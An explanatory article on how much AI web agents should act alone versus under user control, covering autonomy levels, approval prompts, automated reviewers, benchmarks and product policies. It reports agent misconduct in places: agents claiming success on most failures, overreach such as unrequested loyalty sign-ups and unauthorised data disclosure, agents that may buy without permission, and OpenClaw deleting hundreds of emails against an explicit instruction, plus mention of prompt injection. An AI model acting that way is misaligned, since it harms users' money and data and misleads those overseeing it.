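# User control and full automation in AI web agents

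## What a web agent does and what a user can control

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites for a user by reading pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms. It is the browser-based kind of computer-use agent, a wider class of systems that can operate any program through its screen. A chatbot with a search tool mostly finds and summarises pages, while a web agent can also send a job application, return a pair of shoes or change a flight. Some agents are built into a browser, as in Perplexity's Comet, while others, such as Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside.

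A web agent often works inside the user's accounts and with the user's money, and people disagree about how much of a task it should do alone. How much it does alone can affect user agency, which is a person's ability to form, express and carry out their own choices during a task. Users can keep or lose that ability at three points: when the agent consults sources, when it synthesizes them into a summary, comparison or recommendation, and when it takes actions on a site.

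### The loop

Web agents share a basic cycle, which *GapLeak*, a study of agents and privacy (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes as observe, plan, act. Software known as the harness captures the current state of the browser and passes it to a language model together with the user's request. The model works out the next action, and the harness, which does all the clicking and typing, carries it out. The cycle then starts again from the changed page.

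The observation can be a screenshot, the page's code, or the accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers keep for screen readers and similar aids. *Plan-MCTS* (2026), a paper on web navigation, explains that the tree drops decoration and scripts and keeps the buttons, links and input fields with their names and states. With text of this sort, the harness numbers each element and the model replies with something like "click 1582". With a screenshot, the model has to give coordinates instead, according to Iqbal's *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026).

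*Probe to Act* (2026) notes that text is efficient on clean pages but fails when the thing to click exists only visually, while screenshots keep the look of the page but lose its structure, so some agents combine the two. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may also have to scroll to find a button that a text-based agent already has in its copy of the page. Two agents with the same instructions on the same page may therefore see different options.

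*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes in unusual detail a single step by an agent that came second in a 2026 contest on live websites. The model receives the task, the permitted actions, a text history of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five latest screenshots, sometimes with a one-sentence note on what its last action did to the page. It replies with one thought and one action. The action can be to click a point, scroll, fill in a box, go back, or finish with an answer.

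Much can go wrong between that reply and the page. In Han's first full run, every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates because the model received a shrunken copy of the screenshot and the harness treated the model's coordinates as full size. On a set of 24 tasks, the old version solved 8 and a repaired version with the same model solved 20. The new version had other changes too, but Han credits most of the gain to the repair. In another case, the harness reported that a click inside an embedded frame had changed nothing when it had worked, and the model abandoned the attempt. Such errors matter to anyone who supervises an agent through its trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that it shows its user, because the stated reason for a step can be sound even when the click hits something else.

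### Booking a hotel

A user might ask a web agent, "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for three nights from 14 May, near the centre, for no more than €450 in all."

The agent first has to decide where to look. It could open a large booking site, a search engine or the hotels' own pages. The request mentions none of these, so the agent chooses a source before it fills in any fields. Suppose it opens a booking site, enters the city and dates, and submits the search. These actions cost nothing. The site lists 212 hotels in its own order. If the agent reads only the first screen or follows a sponsored entry, it has decided which hotels it will compare. That is also a choice of source, though it looks like ordinary clicking in the trace.

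The agent opens five hotels, reads prices and reviews, and narrows them to two. Hotel A costs €138 a night, or €414 in total, and is a twenty-five-minute walk from the centre. Hotel B is on the main square and costs €149 a night, or €447, plus a city tax of €4 a night paid at the desk, which brings the total to €459. The request leaves open whether the limit includes the tax and whether a twenty-five-minute walk counts as "near". The agent decides both when it writes that Hotel A is the best match. This recommendation is a synthesis, and the actions with consequences come only afterwards, when the agent picks a room, enters a name and card number, keeps or unticks the preselected cancellation insurance, and clicks the button to pay €414.

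Pages can also mislead the agent through dark patterns (interfaces designed to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make) or prompt injection (text that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user). But the agent can choose the wrong source even when no page misleads it. When a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, blocked an early version of Han's agent, it answered from the model's memory instead of from the site. In the hotel case, the agent would then give the user a price that nobody is offering.

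An agent can also use a user's own files and accounts as sources. If a booking form has a field for a second guest's passport number, which the user never supplied, the agent can leave it blank, ask the user, or search the user's mailbox. Cheong and colleagues distinguish between the sources a user has authorised for a task and those the agent can merely reach. They tested three agent frameworks with six models on job applications, shop returns, travel bookings and medical forms. Each form had a required field that only an unauthorised source could fill, along with guidance text that made extra details look useful. Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%. Telling the agents to use only authorised sources helped only partly and often reduced the number of tasks they completed, whereas checking every field just before submission removed over 96% of the disclosures.

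### Control before, during and after the task

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) maps the controls that such agents offer or could offer. The researchers reviewed eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025, interviewed eight practitioners, and then watched 20 people shop or book a holiday rental through a simulated agent that a researcher operated. Most of what follows comes from their list, which covers user queries, explanations, control and expectations.

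Before the task, a user controls the wording of the request and any lasting preferences the agent may consult. If the agent writes a plan, the user may be able to review it before the agent acts or, in co-planning, edit it with the agent. The user may also set standing rules that allow a kind of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first. Current products differ considerably in how detailed these rules can be. For the hotel, the user might name two booking sites, insist on free cancellation and require the agent to ask before paying. These controls take little effort, but they work only for problems the user foresees, and few people think of the city tax when they type the request.

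During the task the user can watch the trace, pause or stop the agent, send it back to an earlier step, or show it how to do something. An approval prompt halts the agent until the user allows or refuses a proposed action. Some systems instead use automated review, in which a second model decides in the user's place. In a takeover, the user operates the browser directly, perhaps to enter the card number, and may then hand control back to the agent. These controls partly replace browser protections that rely on a person being present. Iqbal observes that browsers show a site's address and ask before it may use the camera because they assume a person sees each page and performs each action, which may not be true when an agent is browsing.

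Afterwards, the user can read the trace, compare the confirmation with the request, and try to undo any mistakes. Going back a step in the agent's session clears a wrong date, but it doesn't reverse a non-refundable booking or remove the user from a loyalty scheme that the agent joined without being asked. Joining the scheme is an example of overreach, an action that goes beyond the request. The user can quickly check the dates and price on the confirmation page, but the page doesn't show the 207 hotels the agent never opened.

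### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a common way to describe how much an agent does alone. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. The paper's running example is a research question about the economy. Applied to the hotel example, the levels are as follows.

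| Level and user's role | The hotel booking | Control the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user searches and compares; the agent suggests a filter or summarises reviews on request | Planning the work; calling on the agent, or approving, before it acts |
| 2. Collaborator | Both edit the plan; the agent collects prices while the user reads about neighbourhoods; either can finish the booking | Takeover and handing back; a shared view of progress |
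| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks whether price or distance matters more; the user replies by message | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4. Approver | The agent settles on Hotel A and stops only for the card details and the final click | Approval of consequential actions; a say in what counts as one |
| 5. Observer | The agent books; the user can read the log | An emergency off switch |

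The third and fourth levels are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user questions at both. It asks a consultant about preferences ("What matters to you in a hotel?"), but by the time it asks an approver to confirm a booking ("Book Hotel A for €414?"), it has already chosen the hotel.

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can be at level 2 if its makers let the user step in at any point. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial web agent, at that level. They also suggest measuring the level by running the agent alone, then gradually adding user involvement until it meets a set standard of success. Earlier scales include Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. At least one risk scheme for companies, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification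 Framework (ARC)* (2026), has adopted Feng and colleagues' scale.

A single level can be misleading, though, because a user's role can differ across parts of a task. If an agent picks the sites and the shortlist by itself but asks before it pays, the user is an approver for actions but little more than an observer for the sources and the synthesis.

### Where the dispute comes from

Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the rest. Taking away the easy parts of a job in this way can make the hard parts harder. People are bad at watching. Bainbridge reported from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does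 not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the skills they would need to step in, because they rarely use them.

A hotel booking takes minutes, so the half-hour limit applies more to long jobs or to several agents at once. She also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because it can take more into account than a person can, the person has no good way to tell which decisions to accept. She called the monitor's job "an impossible task". A user who has read none of the reviews is in much the same position when the agent recommends Hotel A.

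In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated the matter at two conferences, and excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and get quick, reversible results. His FilmFinder showed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart, and users narrowed them down with sliders until few enough remained to read the titles. He argued that people who can see and predict what a system does can take responsibility for the outcome. He also thought they would notice things no one had told an agent to look for. For example, his team saw odd lines on a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases and took them for a software bug, but they were drug arrests, all from one county on one day.

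Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that the web was too large, disordered and changeable to lay out on a screen, and that overloaded people have always delegated. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods for its users within limits they set, such as a music CD offered at $12, with a minimum of $9 and two months to find a buyer. The €450 limit on the hotel is the same kind of limit. She accepted that delegation means giving up control over details, but said that "users must never feel out of control" and must be able to bypass the agent when they want to.

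By the end of the debate, Shneiderman and Maes were closer than its title suggests. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive software might be useful beneath a predictable interface, and Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation. She also said she had kept to applications where an error does little harm, such as wrongly suggesting a web page, so her defense of agents did not cover one that can use a credit card.

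Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), took that debate as his starting point and asked when software should act, when it should ask and when it should keep quiet. Several of his twelve principles deal with doubt about what the user wants: weigh the costs and benefits of acting, ask about the uncertainties that matter, make the service easy to stop, and do less but do it correctly when unsure. His test case, LookOut, read incoming e-mail and estimated the probability *p* that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Let *b* be the gain from acting when the user does want it, and *c* the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting then beats doing nothing when

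*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Besides acting or waiting, the software can ask the user. Asking usually gains less than a correct action and loses less than a wrong one, so it is the best choice when the software is moderately confident that the user wants the action. The software waits when its confidence is lower and acts when it is higher. LookOut's users could set these two thresholds themselves, an early form of standing rule.

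Suppose, using invented values for the hotel booking, that letting the agent make the final click saves the user €5 worth of time. If the booking is non-refundable and a wrong one wastes €414, the agent should act only when it is about 99% sure (414/419). If cancellation is free and a mistake causes only €5 worth of inconvenience, being 50% sure is enough. If the agent can also ask the user first, both thresholds rise, provided asking is worthwhile at all. The calculation is easy once *p* and *c* are known, but much of the present disagreement is over whether an agent can estimate them and whether users will answer its questions carefully.

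There are four views on how much of a task users should hand over to a web agent. Supporters of full delegation want the agent to do the whole task and show the user only the result, in this case a confirmed room. A more cautious group would require the user's approval for consequential steps, such as payment, and let the agent do the rest. Advocates of shared work want the user and agent to divide each step, from planning to comparing options to booking. Others would delegate only work that involves no personal judgement, so the agent would collect prices and fill in dates while the user chose where to stay.

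## The case for handing over the whole task

Supporters of full delegation begin with the user's attention, as Maes did in 1997. People use an agent to avoid spending time on a website, so an agent they have to watch is of little use to them. Asking them to approve each step also adds little safety, because they accept nearly every prompt. Agents make fewer mistakes than they used to, and when one does go wrong, a second model can block the action or the agent can undo it. Supporters conclude that asking for consent beforehand is no longer worth the time it takes.

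Companies that build agents make most of these points, though usually about one product at a time and with exceptions.

### Time and effort

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model in September 2026, says that Astra can take over "tedious tasks like filling out online forms" and do many everyday chores faster than the user can. The speed comparison is based on demonstration runs, but speed matters less if the user is doing something else while Astra works.

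The benefit of leaving an agent unwatched is clearer on longer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a test of 108 long computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. OpenAI estimates from simulated timings that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task. A user who leaves the agent alone saves over an hour and a half, while one who watches throughout saves less than an hour. Forty minutes is also longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on keeping watch.

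The gain should be larger for people who find websites hard to use. A blind person with a screen reader hears a booking page one element at a time, and may hear only "button" where the site's designers left out a label. Someone with a tremor may keep hitting the wrong date in a small calendar. An agent replaces this work with one request in ordinary words. Approval prompts and takeovers help these users least, since both may require them to inspect or operate the page they wanted to avoid.

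This part of the case is supported more by reasoning than by measurement. The benchmarks discussed below measure agents working alone, and none compares how disabled users do with and without an agent. Agents that read the accessibility tree depend on the same labels as screen readers, so a badly labeled page can cause both to fail. A person who struggles to read the confirmation page also has fewer ways to catch a mistake on it.

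### Prompts that people accept

The best figures on how people treat approval prompts come from Anthropic, though they concern coding rather than browsing. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

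Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. The acceptance rate alone does not show this, because a careful reader would also accept 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless, and Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Its better evidence is a controlled experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, while automated review blocked most of them.

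When Claude Code shows the same users a whole plan, they refuse it 39% of the time, compared with only 3% for single prompts. Supporters of full delegation can fairly say that step-by-step prompts waste people's time. But full delegation would also remove the chance to review the plan, and the higher refusal rate suggests that users have strong opinions on questions they can judge. In the hotel example, many people would object to a plan to search only one booking site, while few would have a view on whether the agent may click "Continue".

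Experienced users hand over more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that new users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one message. The two trends are compatible because a user who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes off course, which a user who approves every step has little reason to do.

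Anthropic attributes the rise to gradually growing trust, and argues that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It adds that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the rise may come from people changing the setting to suit themselves. People who dislike the agent probably stop using it before session 750, which could also explain part of the rise. And a user who interrupts one turn in eleven is still paying attention to the work rather than seeing only the result.

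Coding also suits delegation better than browsing does. Programmers can restore old versions of their files and run tests. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, writes that checking increasingly relies on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots, rather than on the person. But no test can establish that Hotel A suits the traveller, and someone who books two holidays a year will never build up 750 sessions of experience with the agent's mistakes.

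### How often agents succeed

The strongest evidence of progress comes from the original OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a virtual desktop computer. When it appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. By July 2026 the leading agents scored above 85% (*Desktop-Delta Bench*, 2026), and in August the top agent scored 90.2% (Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026).

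Scores on longer jobs are lower and depend heavily on what counts as success. On OSWorld 2.0, *CUAWright* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a partial score of 67.9% but fully completed only 29 of 105 tasks, or 27.6%. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for the newer Astra is also a partial score. A person who delegates a booking cares about full completion, because a booking with the right hotel and price but the wrong week would still earn most of the marks. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists GPT-6.2 Astra first, at 47.5%.

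Results on websites fall between these extremes. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in working imitations of 20 kinds of site, from e-mail to lodging, with a limit of 50 browser actions per task. OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best result, completing 62.3% of the tasks. Travel tasks were difficult, with a best score of 57.7% (15 of 26). Tasks that spanned several sites were also harder than single-site ones. Codex's score fell from 67.2% to 52.1%, and Claude Code's from 65.7% to 55.2%.

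These scores probably understate how well agents handle ordinary errands, because Kerboua and colleagues screened out tasks that an agent solved on the first attempt. Running the 300 tasks with Codex cost $166, or about 55 cents each. At that price, an agent that fails four times in ten may still be worth using if its failures are obvious and harmless.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday requests on the live web, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. The agent could choose any product, and graders checked its answer against the stated limits, the pages it cited and a scoring guide written for that task. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 42 of the 77. Even the strong systems lost most of their marks on research, often because a claim went further than the page cited for it. These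 are faults in sources and synthesis, and a user who hands over the whole task sees neither the pages nor the comparison.

Products show a similar gap when it comes to paying. Decodo, which sells proxy and web-scraping services, rated 45 agents on ten capabilities by comparing vendors' documentation with practical tests (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*). No agent reached the maximum of 20 points. Completing transactions scored lowest, averaging 0.43 out of 2, according to TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*. Agents often reached the checkout but could not complete the purchase. More than half of those that could handle multi-step work had no documented safeguard before irreversible actions.

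An agent may score low on purchases because its vendor deliberately stops it at the payment page, rather than because the model is weak. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites mix the agent's limits with the site's restrictions. Better models will fix only some of these failures.

Inconsistency across repeated runs is another problem for anyone who wants to hand over a weekly shop. *DeskCraft* (2026) ran an open model, Kimi-K2.6, several times on the same desktop tasks. The model succeeded on 28.7% of them in a single run and on 45.6% at least once in six runs. The share it completed correctly every time fell as the number of runs increased.

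The most awkward finding for full delegation, though, is that agents may claim success when they have failed. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent that scored 82.9 on OSWorld, against a human reference of 72.4, but claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failures. A user who saw only the final message would have missed most of these failures. *WebPageBench* (2026) compared agents' reports with site logs and also found the opposite error. Agents using the graphical interface gave no completion signal for between one in nine and one in four of the tasks they had solved. After a purchase, that error could lead the user to buy the same thing twice.

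Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *CUAWright*'s analysis of failures, the older GPT-5.5 most often misread the task, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often produced work that looked right but was not precise enough.

Nearly all these tests measure an agent working alone, from request to result. Feng and colleagues suggest that testing agents this way is one reason researchers keep aiming for full automation. It also means that the scores don't measure how many failures the agent would have avoided by asking the user a brief question.

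### A second model as reviewer

The case for delegation does not depend on agents being perfect if something other than the user can stop their worst mistakes. Automated review is meant to do this. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps.

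In the design Anthropic describes, harmless operations, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For everything else, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the reviewing model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the decision. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the content of pages and files so that a prompt injection cannot reach the reviewer. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system consults the user.

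In Anthropic's tests, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, or about nine. The fast filter alone would have missed 6.6% of those cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more missed overreach in exchange for fewer interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite that work's history.

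Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn the checks off. It says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and does not offer it as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

OpenAI's results suggest that review matters less as agents improve. On an internal safety test of computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure score of 22.0% alone and 4.3% with OpenAI's Auto-review. Astra scored 2.4% alone and 1.8% with review. This is good evidence for the supporters' claim that agents are becoming safer to leave unsupervised, at least for the kinds of harm the test covers.

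Automated review guards mainly against overreach, however, and leaves the user's choice of sources and the synthesis unprotected. Suppose a reviewer built like Anthropic's receives the request for a Lisbon hotel under €450 and a proposed payment of €414 for three nights. It should approve the payment, and it might well stop the agent from joining a loyalty scheme. But its input doesn't include the booking site, so it cannot detect that the agent skipped 207 hotels or counted a twenty-five-minute walk as "near the centre".

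### Undoing mistakes

The last part of the argument is that an agent can repair harm that nobody prevented. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, call this harm recovery and treat it as an optimisation problem. The computer starts in a harmful state. A recovery is a sequence of actions and the states they lead to, scored by how well people would think the agent had handled it. The agent should choose the plan with the highest expected score among those that end in a safe state.

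Li and colleagues asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices, and identified eight qualities that mattered to them, including speed, thoroughness, side effects and respect for the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 judgements between pairs of plans, in which people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. Agreement was low on the 130 pairs that two people rated, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that cleans up without asking will therefore often do it in a way its user would not have chosen.

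Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual computer, each of which begins after an agent has done some damage. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To recover well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right place and tell the people affected. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone with two versions that drafted ten plans and picked one. People preferred the result to the plain model's about 67% of the time when a small model trained on the human judgements picked the plan, and 61% of the time when a general model picked it using the eight qualities.

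So agents can learn to recover in ways people like better. But the comparisons don't measure how often agents fully repaired the damage, and agents in BackBench know from the start that something has gone wrong. Outside the test, an agent would have to notice the problem itself, and one that ends most of its failures by claiming success probably wouldn't.

Restoring the computer can't always undo a purchase or a message. In Li and colleagues' model, a state consists of the computer's screen, files, running programs and network. Deleting the spreadsheet from the chat restores that state, but a colleague who has already read the salaries still knows them. Likewise, the agent can cancel a refundable room in a minute, but for a non-refundable one it can only ask the hotel for a refund. Li and colleagues accept that some harm is irreversible and that recovery can only reduce it. They present recovery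 as an addition to prevention and warn that it could weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

Under Horvitz's rule, with the invented values used earlier, free cancellation lowered the confidence the agent needed before booking from about 99% to 50%. As a rough comparison, the best travel score in *WebArena-Pro*, 57.7%, would meet the lower threshold but fall far short of the higher one, even allowing for the difficulty of the tasks.

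Designers can make some final actions reversible by adding a delay, as e-mail programs do when they hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send". An agent could similarly hold a payment for an hour. The delay helps only if the user checks during that hour, which makes it much like an approval prompt with "yes" as the default. If a user does not reply to a question, OpenAI's Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but it waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

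## The case for approving only the steps that matter

Most commercial web agents search, compare and fill in forms alone, then stop for the user's approval before steps such as a purchase, a message or a deletion. Supporters of this compromise accept that people approve prompts by reflex when there are many, but think an agent should ask rarely rather than never. Booking the Lisbon hotel might take forty clicks, of which only one or two commit the user to anything. Someone who sees two prompts has more reason to read them than someone who sees forty, and those two cover the mistakes that cost money.

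### Operator and what came after

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early product of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Searching for shoes needed no approval, but Operator had to ask before buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It refused some tasks, such as trading shares.

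OpenAI first ran the agent without these safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which would have taken only minutes to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. These results support the compromise, because a person who checked every step would have spent most of their effort on errors that hardly mattered.

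In a test of 607 tasks with the safeguards on, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. If the same rate held for the original 100 requests, and users caught every mistake they were asked about, the five serious errors would fall to 0.4. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, which is close to that ideal, so it seems to assume that users rarely approve a mistake.

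Operator had two further controls. In takeover mode, as OpenAI described it at launch, the user typed passwords and payment details directly into the browser while the agent took no screenshots. In watch mode, which applied on sensitive sites such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI has since loosened the requirement that users watch the agent. When it released Operator's successor in July 2025, it kept watch mode for sensitive contexts but said it might revisit it (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the current cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer, and it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. The help page doesn't describe a watch mode. Sign-in is now stricter in one way, because a second model checks the login page for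 signs of phishing before the user enters a password, but the session then stays open for later tasks.

OpenAI used to train a single confirmation policy into the model. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, it moved the policy into a system message, a set of standing instructions from the company, and trained the model to follow it. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the company can now correct the policy quickly and that developers can adjust it for their own products. Users could not adjust it at release. The model scored 1.00 in tests of confirmation before financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 0.94 on confirmations in general.

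Anthropic's browser extension has moved further from asking users for approval. In its older side panel, Claude can propose a plan that lists the sites it will visit, and once the user approves the plan, Claude needs permission to depart from it. The newer panel has no such plan and starts in automatic mode, in which an automated review checks each action, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Users of Claude Code refuse whole plans far more often than single prompts, so the plan may have been the more useful check.

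When Google launched auto browse in Chrome, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the "buy" button themselves, as well as the "post" button on social media. Users still have to complete payments themselves, but Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* now lists sending communications among the actions that need only a confirmation.

### How a step comes to need approval

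In the hotel booking, the first permission is for the website. OpenAI's Chrome extension asks before using each new host (an address such as example.com), and the user can allow it for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. The cloud browser has three general settings: "always ask" sends every request to the user, "auto approve" has ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, and "always allow", which OpenAI advises against, opens every site. Even on an allowed site, the user must still confirm a payment separately.

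Google lets Gemini choose which sites to use but limits those choices in software. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a gatekeeper that must approve each site before the agent can add it to a task. The gatekeeper never sees page content, so a malicious page cannot manipulate it directly. The full design lets the agent only read some sites but also click and type on others, though the first version did not yet make that distinction.

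Of these controls, only site permissions directly affect which sources the agent uses, and they mainly concern safety and relevance. A user who allows a booking site has not agreed that it is the best place to look, or that the agent may stop searching at the sponsored hotel at the top of the list.

Once the agent is on the site, the system has to decide which actions are consequential. Operator's policy based this on severity and reversibility. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) separates three properties: the type of action (such as reading, deleting, sending or spending), the sensitivity of the data, and whether the action affects other people, money or the physical world. Reading a bank statement, for example, exposes financial data without changing anything, so a system that looked only at the type of action would allow it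 without approval.

In Yan's design, a program sits between the agent and its tools and applies the user's standing rules (allow, ask or never) before any action runs. If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest, and if it cannot classify an action with confidence, it asks the user. For example, if a user allows messages but never access to private information, an agent that tried to fetch a passport scan and email it to a hotel could send the email but not fetch the scan. Rules save effort only when people choose "allow" or "never", and participants in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask".

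The labels can be wrong. Yan used a language model to label 100 tools it had not seen, many of them deliberately ambiguous. The model agreed with human judges on the main type of action for 90% of the tools, and on the complete set of action types for 69%. It also labels each tool as a whole, without seeing individual requests, so an email to a friend and an email to a whole company get the same label.

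Classification is even harder on websites, because a web agent mostly clicks instead of calling tools with names and descriptions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a click has little meaning in itself but can confirm a destructive operation. The instruction "click 1582" might press "Continue" on one page and "Pay now" on the next. Chrome deals with this partly through a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, that the agent may not enter without confirmation. Chrome has no such list for purchases and messages. Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", and says Google is still working on edge cases and grey areas.

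The prompt usually describes the next action and lets the user inspect the page. Before sending an email, Operator showed the draft in the browser and prompted the user to confirm. In the newer Claude panel's manual mode, the user can allow an action once, allow all actions on that website, or refuse. Allowing all actions creates a standing rule mid-task, when the user probably wants to finish. Even then, Anthropic requires separate approval for downloads, entering sensitive information and granting authorizations.

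### The main products in late 2026

This table compares the three companies' browser agents, based on their help pages from August to November 2026. The Anthropic column describes the newer side panel in its default mode.

| | OpenAI: cloud browser | Anthropic: Claude in Chrome | Google: auto browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a task | Asks before each new site | Starts without a plan; a model reviews each action | Shows a plan; the user presses "Start Task" |
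| Paying | Asks in chat, then may pay | May not make purchases | User takes over to complete the payment |
| Sending messages | Asks if the message is hard to reverse or commits the user | Reviewing model may block the action or ask | Asks |
| Deleting | Asks if the deletion is hard to reverse | May not delete permanently | Asks before modifying the user's data |
| Signing in | User fills in a secure form; the session persists | User can approve each login through 1Password (Mac only, in beta) | Uses Google Password Manager with the user's permission |
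| User looks away | Keeps working, even with the computer off | Keeps working while Chrome is open; can send alerts | User can browse other sites, but Google advises monitoring |

The products differ most on payment. For the hotel, ChatGPT could pay the €414 after a "yes" in the chat, Gemini would take the user to the payment page and stop, and Claude would have to leave the purchase to the user. Anthropic has the strictest payment rule of the three companies but also the loosest general setting. Its "Skip all approvals" mode has no automatic checks on Claude's actions, although Claude is still barred from making purchases or permanently deleting anything. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes the extension as "still risky" even with its safety classifiers.

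Google's advice to users is hard to reconcile with the promise of saving their attention. Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk and holds the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. It also warns that Gemini may buy something without permission or report a task as done when it isn't. A user who follows this advice has to watch the steps between the prompts too. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies blaming their algorithms when something goes wrong. An approval prompt could also help a company avoid blame if it mainly produced a record that the user had agreed.

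A test version of Apple's Safari 27 has an interface that lets outside agents read and operate pages. *A cleaner way to let AI use my browser* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes connecting an agent by running a command and turning on two browser settings, one of which allows remote automation and external agents. It does not mention Safari requiring approval for individual actions, so any prompt before a purchase would presumably have to come from the agent.

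### A request in words and an enforced gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can connect to email and other services, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, but OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails anyway.

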